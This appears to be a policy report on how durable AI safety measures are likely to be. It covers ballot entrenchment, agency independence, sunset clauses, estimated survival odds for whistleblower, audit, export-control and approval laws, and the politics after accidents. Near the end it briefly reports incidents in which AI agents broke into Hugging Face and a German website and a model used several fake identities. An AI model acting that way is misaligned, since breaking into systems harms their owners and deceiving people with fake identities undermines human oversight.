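On the same day in 2020, Californians approved Proposition 22, which used a stronger form of entrenchment for a very different purpose. A 2019 law had threatened to make drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft employees, with a minimum wage and paid sick leave. Proposition 22 made them independent contractors with fewer benefits. Uber and Lyft financed much of the campaign, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024). The gig companies spent $224 million in total, according to a CalMatters headline listed in GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*.

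According to the California Supreme Court's *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024), Proposition 22 passed with 58.6% of the vote, but amending it requires a seven-eighths vote in each house of the legislature. Eleven of the 80 Assembly members, or six of the 40 senators, can therefore block any amendment. Even a seven-eighths vote can't change app-based drivers' status as independent contractors, because under the measure's own terms such a change would not further its purpose.

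Drivers and a union challenged Proposition 22. A trial judge struck it down, partly because it limited the legislature's power over workers' compensation. In July 2024 the California Supreme Court upheld the clause on drivers' status but left open whether the initiative could restrict future legislation in this way. SCOCAblog's *Castellanos is about framing* warns that opponents could challenge whatever the legislature does next as an amendment that needs a seven-eighths vote.

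The clause has not blocked every change. An appeals court struck down a provision that treated laws on collective bargaining as amendments, and in 2025 legislators gave ride-hailing drivers a way to unionise, though the drivers remain contractors. An AI company could use the same device to limit its liability for accidents, and it could probably afford a bigger campaign than safety advocates could.

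### Agencies and their funding

Independent agencies are supposed to keep enforcing a law after the people who passed it have left office. Since 1914, US law had allowed presidents to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without giving any of these reasons. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Court upheld the firing by six votes to three and overturned a 1935 precedent. Congress could create a federal AI commission modeled on the FTC, but it could no longer count on that model to keep a president from firing the commissioners. The ruling does not cover state agencies such as California's.

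Guaranteed funding helps an agency only if its leaders want to spend it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't need Congress to approve it each year. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 a new acting director told the bureau's staff to stop most of their work, and that July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

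### Letting people sue

A law that lets injured people sue can be enforced even if regulators are unwilling to act. In 2008 Illinois restricted companies' use of fingerprints and face scans and let people claim at least $1,000 for each violation. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle one case. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 that only its attorney general could enforce, and the state did not file its first lawsuit under that law until 2022.

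Private lawsuits can also give companies a strong motive to change the law. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation, which exposed the restaurant chain White Castle to a possible $17 billion in damages. The legislature limited the damages the following year. Proposition 24 had avoided this problem by allowing private lawsuits only over data breaches, for $100 to $750 per person per incident.

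Rules against AI catastrophes are harder to enforce through private lawsuits, because a developer can skip a safety test without injuring anyone. Employees are an exception, since California's frontier law lets whistleblowers sue a developer that retaliates against them. When a law protects identifiable people, legislators still have to decide whether those people can enforce it. Gaikwad and colleagues found that a North Carolina document tells state agencies to notify people affected by AI but also says that it creates no enforceable right.

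### Matching laws and timing

If several states have the same rule, a company gains little by getting one of them to repeal it. But identical rules can share a weakness. About a dozen states had adopted California's plan to phase out most new petrol cars by 2035, which needed federal permission. In June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution of Congress that cancelled the permission, undermining the plan in every state that had adopted it. California is challenging the resolution in court. State AI laws don't need federal permission, but a single act of Congress could override them all. Laws that use the same computing threshold will also become outdated at the same time.

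A long gap before a rule takes effect gives opponents time to act, as it did with Colorado's and the EU's AI rules and with the 1977 airbag rule, which no car ever had to meet. But putting every requirement into effect immediately can also go wrong, as it did with the poorly tested seat-belt interlock.

California's Proposition 24 took effect in stages. The new privacy agency, its funding and its power to write regulations started immediately. Most of the new duties on businesses began in January 2023, and the state's older privacy law stayed in force until then. An AI law could similarly start with an office and incident reporting, then add audits once there are enough qualified auditors.

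### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress included one in its 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons. About two-thirds of Americans wanted to keep the ban, but it expired in 2004 because its opponents only had to prevent a vote. The 2022 statute on federal AI inventories has a five-year time limit.

A deadline can improve a law if both sides want something from the renewal. In 2015, surveillance powers that Congress had granted after the September 11 attacks were about to expire. Critics used the deadline to end the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, while supporters kept most of the other powers. AI safety rules would be in a weaker position, because the companies they regulate might be happy to see them expire.

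A review clause is safer for a rule's supporters than a sunset clause, because the rule stays in force if nobody acts. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's frontier law every year and recommend changes. If legislators ignore the recommendations, the law remains in force, even with outdated definitions.

### Giving opponents less to fight

Patashnik, whose research on backlash is discussed earlier, has suggested ways to make opponents less likely to organise against policies whose beneficiaries are too scattered or marginalised to defend them easily. Governments can wait until a programme is well established before making it more redistributive, watch for reforms that threaten people's identity or status, and rely more on taxes that people hardly notice. He doesn't think these methods can remove opposition entirely.

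For AI, lawmakers could start with light duties and tighten them later, as Illinois did by delaying its audits for a year. They could also consult open-source programmers before writing rules that seem to treat their work as suspect, and charge developers for inspections instead of adding a visible fee to users' bills. Hiding a cost from voters may help a rule last, but it also makes it harder for them to judge whether the rule is worth having.

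### The case against entrenchment

A majority in 2026 has no better claim to govern than a majority in 2036, which will know much more about AI and have to live with the results. For this reason, under British constitutional doctrine, Parliament generally cannot bind its successors. Entrenchment also favours whoever wins first. Safety advocates who want to lock in their victories have to accept that industry may do the same, as ride-hailing and delivery companies did with California's Proposition 22.

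Early rules are also likely to contain mistakes. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. SB 1047's $100 million threshold for training costs could have had the same problem. In January 2025, a few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

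Fixed computing thresholds can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, many of them probably far from the frontier by then. The research group Epoch AI concludes that governments will have to raise such thresholds or cope with a large number of models.

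The thresholds can also miss important models. When the EU drafted its law, pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, took 90 to 99% of the computing used in training. Epoch AI notes that developers now rely more on later training and on data generated by other models, which the rules often don't count.

Whether entrenchment is worthwhile depends on how likely the rule is to be right and how likely a good rule is to be repealed. Suppose a rule is worth 10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, and has a 60% chance of being right. If nobody can repeal it, its average value is 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If later legislators repeal every bad rule, but lobbyists also get half of the good ones repealed, the average is 3 (0.6 × 0.5 × 10), so flexibility is slightly better. With an 80% chance of being right, the figures become 6 and 4, and entrenchment is better. The two are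 equal when the chance is two-thirds. The details of many AI rules probably have a lower chance than that of being right, though a basic duty to report serious accidents seems to have a much higher one.

### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate well later. They think AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that its risks are deeply uncertain, and that governments will have to oversee it in some form. Building the capacity to do so takes years, so they want governments to start immediately. They favour reporting duties, whistleblower protection, audits, government testing, better security at AI companies and much more hiring of experts. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and innovation to be little affected.

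One objection is that a government with more power over AI may use it too soon or abuse it. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures mostly help the government gather information, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, and cite a dispute in which the Trump administration appeared to use powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in contract negotiations.

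Winter and Bullock's approach makes sense if governments can still pass strict rules when they need them. Callander's argument about the growing influence of industry is a reason to doubt that they can. The abandoned Commerce Department rule also shows that even a very light measure needs some legal protection. Winter and Bullock partly address the problem by asking Congress to write the government's AI testing center into law and fund it. Keeping options open therefore requires making some things hard to undo, though institutions more than restrictions.

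### When a later government controls the oversight

A durable institution can end up in the hands of people with worse intentions than those who built it. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, considers a government that sets up careful checks on its own use of AI and is then replaced by one that wants to abuse its power. To harass political opponents through a traditional agency, the new leaders would need the cooperation of many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to the press. With an automated review system, a few loyal staff could rewrite each decision until it passed, then reuse the wording that worked.

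In Peterson's model, the total risk is A + (1 − A) × H, where A is the chance that open abuse succeeds and H is the chance that abuse within the rules does. If new procedures cut A from 30% to 10% but raise H from 5% to 10%, the total falls from about 34% to 19%. If further procedures cut A only to 8% but raise H to 20%, the total rises again to about 26%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how more standardised oversight can eventually increase the risk.

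The model shows that this could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does, and it covers governments' own AI systems rather than rules for developers. But an office that licenses frontier models could create a similar danger. Officials might learn which technical objections courts accept and use them to delay a company that had criticised the president.

Peterson suggests limiting how many times insiders can test the system, keeping the reviewers separate from the people who carry out decisions, and making abuses quick to challenge and reverse. He doesn't recommend weaker records or less review. For a licensing office, the equivalents of his suggestions might be firm deadlines, published reasons and a fast appeal to a court.

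### Goals, institutions and technical details

*The Quest for Durability* uses the political scientist Peter Hall's distinction between a policy's goals, the instruments that serve them, and the settings of those instruments. In an AI law, the goal might be to prevent catastrophic accidents, the instrument an annual audit, and the setting a threshold of 10^26 operations. Goals usually change least often and settings most often. The case against entrenchment is strongest for settings, since they depend on facts that can change within months.

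The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets governments speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement. They did so several times in the 1990s. Similarly, under Proposition 24, legislators can't easily weaken the law's purpose, but the agency can update several definitions as technology changes.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can change the computing threshold, but not the decision to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock point out that this decision has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one.

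An agency that can update the details can also weaken them, for example by raising a threshold until no company qualifies. The duty to give reasons offers some protection. Legislators could add more by requiring the definition to always cover the developers of, say, the ten most capable models, which the agency would have to identify. Kaplan warns that developers could easily game one proposed measure, how well a model predicts text, so the agency would be wise to use several measures.

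## Which AI safety measures are likely to survive

Careful drafting can slow an attack on a law, but the law still needs people who want to keep it, or opponents who don't care enough to fight. AI safety measures differ widely in this respect. The older cases suggest six questions to ask about each one:

1. Do ordinary users feel the cost?
2. How strong are the losers, and how much do they lose?
3. Does an organised group benefit?
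4. How hard is the legal form to reverse?
5. Does support depend on constant public attention?
6. Is the measure tied to one party?

The table applies these questions to the United States. The last column gives the estimated chance that a measure will still be in law, keep its main protection and have someone enforcing it five years after it takes effect. For the government's testing center and chip export controls, which already exist, the five years start in December 2026. The estimates are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and a well-informed person could disagree with most of them by 15 or 20 percentage points.

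| Measure | Do users feel it? | Losers | Organised beneficiary | Reversal | Needs attention? | Tied to a party? | Chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | No | Strong, but lose little | Employees and their lawyers | Hard | Little | No | 85% |
| Transparency and incident reporting | No | Strong, but lose little | Weak | Hard | Little | No | 80% |
| Government testing bodies | No | Weak | Security agencies | Easy | Some | No | 70% |
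| Outside audits | No | Strong | Auditors, still few | Hard | Some | No | 60% |
| Chatbot rules for children | Yes, if they require age checks | Strong | Child safety groups | Hard, except in court | Little | No | 60% |
| Liability | No | Strong | Trial lawyers | Hard | Little | Partly | 55% |
| Approval before release | Sometimes | Very strong | Weak | Hard, if a statute | Some | Not yet | 50% |
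| Chip export controls | No | Very strong | Weak | Easy | Some | No | 45% |
| Limits on capability growth | Eventually | Very strong | Weak | Varies | A lot | Not yet | 20% |
| Data center moratoria | Rarely | Strong | Neighbours | Easy | A lot | Partly | 20% |

### Reporting, whistleblowers and testing

Whistleblower protection is the measure most likely to survive, mainly because no company wants to argue in public for punishing employees who report dangers. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that circulated in the House in June 2026, took its whistleblower provisions from earlier bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Disputes at AI companies also keep giving more people a personal stake in whistleblower protection. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees,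 one of whom said concern for safety was the reason.

Courts are the main threat to whistleblower laws. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a 2010 law against retaliation covered only employees who had reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The ruling removed that law's protection from people who had complained only to a manager, without a vote in Congress.

Transparency and incident reporting should last because developers already do much of this and officials of both parties want the information. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety plans, even though the federal government had turned against stricter rules. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has also told companies to report incidents.

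The strongest evidence against this rating is the reporting duty President Biden imposed on developers, which required less of them than the state laws do and lasted only 15 months. But that duty depended on an executive order, while the state laws are statutes. A federal statute could still override them, and DLA Piper thought the June draft might have overridden three state laws on frontier developers.

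Both parties have found a use for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as a testing body, but it still has no statute establishing it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes one of several proposals to write it into law. That would help the center survive but would not guarantee it. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding, and has never repealed the statute that created it.

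### Outside audits

Developers are beginning to pay for auditors before any law requires it. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord with AI companies, which the vice-president presented as a way to work with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, but a company that already has an auditor loses less from a law that requires one.

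An organised constituency is also forming. Fathom, a group that wants a market of independent verifiers for AI, praised the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026. As introduced, it would have had the Commerce Department license and oversee the verifiers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Licensing could make auditors less willing to please the companies that pay them, since they might lose their licence for a superficial audit.

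Companies' willingness to be audited has limits, however. California's legislators had to drop audits to pass their frontier AI law, and NetChoice, a technology industry group, told the Washington Examiner that the federal bill's audits could endanger trade secrets. Senator Adam Schiff argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation should require every company to have independent monitors. The voluntary audits may help his case by making the practice normal, or they may lead Congress to conclude that a law is unnecessary.

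### Chatbot rules for children and liability

Rules on chatbots for children are likely to survive because parents support them and neither party wants to oppose them. Attorneys general also have a political reason to enforce them. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

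Courts threaten rules on minors' use of chatbots more than voters do. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children on free speech grounds, and lower courts have since blocked several state laws on minors' use of social media. Narrow rules do better. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. A ban on chatbots having sexual conversations with minors would therefore probably survive a court challenge more easily than a ban on minors using chatbots at all.

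Liability laws have unusually good defenders. Trial lawyers are organised, give generously to politicians and earn money from successful lawsuits. Courts can also apply these laws without waiting for a regulator, and the eight states' lawsuit relies on consumer protection law that existed long before ChatGPT. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for what their models do to third parties, which could bring in richer plaintiffs, such as companies hacked by someone else's AI agents. Unlike most victims of dangerous products, these companies can afford lawyers.

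However, Congress has repeatedly shielded industries from lawsuits. In 2005 it barred most suits against gun manufacturers over crimes committed with their products, which ended cases that several cities had brought. AI companies could ask for similar protection in return for accepting a testing law. It is also unclear what developers would be liable for. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework for frontier AI and considered liability the hardest part to pin down, because the proposal stated it only as a single principle.

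### Chip export controls

US export controls on AI chips have survived a change of president, but they have become weaker. The Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration also blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits, but reversed that decision within months. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department reviews such sales case by case instead of usually refusing them.

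An administration can move this quickly because Congress exempted export controls from most of the procedures that protect other agency rules. The Commerce Department doesn't have to invite public comments or give a court the kind of reasoned analysis that the Reagan administration had to provide for dropping the airbag requirement. Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, stands to gain billions of dollars from each relaxation of the controls.

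Congress may make the controls harder to relax. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a Senate bill from April 2026, would require licences to export certain chips. AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026) lists two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors. At the December hearings on diverted chips, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Hashim and colleagues expect more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats control Congress. A smuggling scandal could lead to stricter enforcement, but it also shows how many chips can be smuggled out while the text of a rule stays the same.

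Chips will remain easier to regulate than software because inspectors can count them and very few factories can make the best ones. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared the regulation of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that effective controls have mostly focused on physical things. Some restriction on selling chips to China will therefore probably remain in 2031. The 45% estimate reflects doubt about whether it will still cover the chips that matter.

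### Limits on capability growth

Several proposals would limit how powerful AI systems can become, or how quickly they can advance. The SAFE draft would let CAISI limit the growth of a company's models or the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated research. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go further, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

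California may act before Congress does. A report that Governor Newsom commissioned recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor by itself, and to order emergency shutdowns. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised to start work on the recommendations with legislators in January.

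At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for the voluntary limits described earlier on how far AI may exceed human ability. Kaplan replied that the proposed measure, how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought it would push companies towards training that improves a model's abilities without improving its predictions.

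Limits on capability growth get a low rating mainly because their cost to developers rises every month. A company barred from training a better model loses customers, investors and perhaps staff, and it can always argue that a competitor abroad faces no such limit. An international agreement would remove that objection, but in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the two leading AI countries were the only ones where people did not prefer international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

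The best argument for a higher rating is that some companies are asking for limits, and a growing number of members of Congress want to ban recursive self-improvement. If every leading developer and both governments accepted a limit, it might have an even chance of lasting five years. A limit in one country, or one that depends on promises, would probably last only until a developer fell behind.

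### Data center moratoria

Voters have supported almost every local restriction on data centers, but moratoriums are temporary, and states can override towns. In November 2014, 59% of voters in Denton, Texas, voted to ban fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, inside the city. The oil industry turned to the state legislature, which in May 2015 took away cities' power to impose such bans. Data center developers could also turn to state legislatures, with help from construction unions that want the work.

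Fracking also provides the best counterexample. New York's governor banned it statewide in 2014, and the legislature made the ban permanent in 2020. A statewide ban on large data centers could also last, particularly where the industry has not yet built much. Permanent local bans would also survive more often than the 20% in the table, if the state government does not override them.

### Approval before release

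The federal government already approves some AI releases, although no statute provides for this. An executive order of June 2, 2026 stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got permission for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump, but the sequence of events supports its description.

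In an August letter, five Democratic senators asked the administration which legal powers it was relying on (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would replace the administration's improvised decisions with a legal requirement for approval. The SAFE draft would also let the Commerce secretary block a dangerous model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte no longer sponsors, would also let the government block models but sets no binding safety standards.

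Democrats can't pass any of these bills alone, because most Senate bills need 60 votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Trump's opposition to regulation had made consensus hard to reach in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), but some Republican votes look available. Senator Josh Hawley co-wrote an earlier bill for compulsory testing, covered in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, and Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah sponsors the SAFE draft.

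Suppose that Congress does pass an approval law in 2027, and that public opinion then turns. What happens depends on how it turns.

People might turn against the law itself, most likely because a delay has deprived them of something, such as a model that doctors in Europe are already using while American officials are still testing it. The history of drug approval suggests that Congress would loosen the law before repealing it. Congress could give hospitals special access to models still under review, or set a deadline after which models are approved automatically if the agency hasn't decided. Such a deadline would be dangerous because models could be approved only because the agency lacked the staff to review them in time.

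If public attention faded instead, the law would probably stay in force, since developers would still need permission to release a model. Testing would suffer first. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a release requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. Congress could cut both without amending the law. Developers frustrated by slow reviews might then offer to pay for faster ones, as drug companies do, and gain the same influence over the agency.

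Public anger at AI would protect the approval law but could make officials even more cautious than regulators usually are. Officials might also come under pressure to block a model because it threatens jobs, even if the law mentions only catastrophes. Developers who challenged such a decision in court would have a good chance of winning, and each defeat would make the agency look reckless or biased.

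Party conflict seems the most dangerous of the four. A president who disliked the law could leave it in place and have loyal officials approve everything. A president who disliked a particular company could have its models held up. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 decision on the Federal Trade Commission, Congress can't rely on preventing this by making the agency's leaders hard to fire. Approval is not yet associated with either party, since a Republican administration practises it and a Democratic senator, Schiff, wants to write it into law. If Schiff's bill became the Democrats' main achievement on AI, Republicans might come to oppose putting approval into law, even though their own president had already practised it.

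### After a serious accident

The effect of a serious accident on an approval law would depend on which model caused it. If the model came from abroad or from a company that had evaded the law, the accident would be an argument for stricter enforcement. The law would be less likely to survive an accident caused by a model that officials had approved.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the closest precedent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft after leaving much of the work to Boeing employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The accidents badly damaged the FAA's reputation, but Congress kept certification and in December 2020 gave the agency more control over the company employees who do the work. An AI approval law would probably survive a similar failure, with tougher tests and perhaps different people running them.

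Smaller accidents have had less effect. By early September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and a German website, and Britain's AI Security Institute had described an Anthropic model using several fake identities. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found that Congress was occupied with other things. The incidents did affect the content of bills. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the act after the Hugging Face break-in. The writer Nate Silver, quoted by Hashim and colleagues, guessed that one major disruption to banking or aviation would be enough to change what politicians consider possible.

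An accident might also build more support for a power to shut models off than for a requirement to approve them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). That idea is easy to understand after a disaster. A shutdown power places little burden on developers until someone uses it, so it would probably last longer than an approval requirement. However, it would not help with a danger that nobody noticed in time.

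### Do durable rules have to be weak?

The measures most likely to survive mostly require what developers already do, so companies have little reason to fight them. Compromises made to pass a bill also leave companies with little reason to fight it. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, before political support moved to published safety plans. The durability of the strict provisions that legislators drop before passage is never tested.

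How strict a safety measure is doesn't determine whether it survives. Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers was weak, and it disappeared quickly. Drug approval and aircraft certification are strict, but they have lasted for generations, partly because companies benefit from them too. An approval requirement for AI models would last longer if buyers insisted on approved models. Congress could give developers a stronger incentive to support the requirement by protecting them from lawsuits over approved models, but that would weaken liability, including the penalty for a developer that misled the testers.

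A strict rule can also be worth passing even if it is less likely to last. Suppose a reporting law reduces the risk of a catastrophe by 2% while it is in force, and an approval law reduces it by 10%. In the table, the reporting law has an 80% chance of lasting and the approval law 50%. If a law that doesn't last has no effect, the reporting law reduces the risk by 1.6% on average (0.8 × 2%) and the approval law by 5% (0.5 × 10%). The approval law would be the worse choice only if its chance of lasting fell below 16%. The 2% and 10% figures are invented, and the comparison assumes Congress would pass either law. It also ignores the damage a defeat can do. After Australia abolished its carbon price in 2014, almost nine years passed before parliament put firmer limits on the emissions of large industrial sites.

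When a measure takes effect matters as much as its chance of survival. *Policy can still work on short timelines* quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as saying there may be about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year. If he is roughly right, a three-year rule that starts next spring is worth more than a thirty-year rule that starts in 2029. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If the president signed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, two months before a presidential election. Experience in Colorado and the EU shows that a law is vulnerable during such a wait.

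### Can a weak rule grow stronger?

American drug law became stricter in stages. The first federal statute, in 1906, dealt mostly with false labels and impure ingredients. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required proof that new drugs worked and official approval before they could be sold. State AI laws have become stricter much faster, with Illinois adding audits to California's model within a year.

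Chemical regulation shows that a safety law can stay in force for decades and still be weak. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market stay there without testing. Over the next forty years the Environmental Protection Agency required tests on only about 200 of them, and in 1991 a court overturned most of its ban on asbestos. Congress did not strengthen the law until 2016. The chemical industry accepted the change partly because states had begun to pass stricter laws.

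The chemical case suggests that a weak federal AI law is more likely to grow if it lets states go further. The bills have improved on this point. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The revised version sets a minimum that states can exceed. So does the SAFE draft, which its sponsors call "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

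Preemption of state laws could return in negotiations for Republican votes. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September combined a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws. Safety advocates disagree about how much preemption to accept in exchange for a strong federal rule. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed by then, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

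Hashim's objection to Anthropic's draft bill is more serious if a weak law blocks these routes. He argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A law that only requires reports can later supply evidence for a stricter one, but it is much harder to strengthen a law that also bars courts and states from acting against developers.

### How AI differs from the older cases

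Vermeer warns that no past technology perfectly matches AI, and observes that people already use comparisons to justify the rules they favour. Someone who wants strict rules can cite thalidomide, and an opponent can cite Europe's GM crops. Four differences between AI and these cases affect how well they can predict the durability of AI rules.

AI changes much faster than drugs do. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 were 24 years apart, and the companies that run clinical trials grew over decades. An AI rule may have to show benefits before there are enough auditors or compliance staff to defend it. Faster change also shortens the wait for the next incident, so the public may have less time to lose interest.

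AI also has very few leading developers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States, few enough that the government might test every important model itself. With so few companies, one that supports a rule can split the opposition, as Anthropic has done. But so few companies can also easily agree on a weak rule in private. If cheaper training lets dozens of companies catch up, a law written for five could face much broader opposition.

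AI has a billion users, far more than any nuclear plant or GM crop had when governments restricted it, and they could use AI to organise against a rule. Measures that apply to future models or happen inside companies therefore have better chances in the table. Mass use can also help a rule survive, because far more people will experience AI's failures directly than ever had direct contact with a nuclear reactor.

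Opponents of AI rules can point to rivalry between countries, an argument that motorcyclists never had. But rivals can still accept limits, as they have with nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but according to Vermeer only ten have ever acquired them. Controls on nuclear material helped, because it is scarce and physical. The United States also long restricted exports of strong encryption software, almost as if it were a weapon, but relaxed most of the limits in 2000, after similar products had become available abroad. Chips are more like nuclear material, but a finished model that anyone can copy is like encryption software, so a rule that depends on keeping such a model inside one country's borders could fail even if voters, companies and both parties all wanted to keep the rule.
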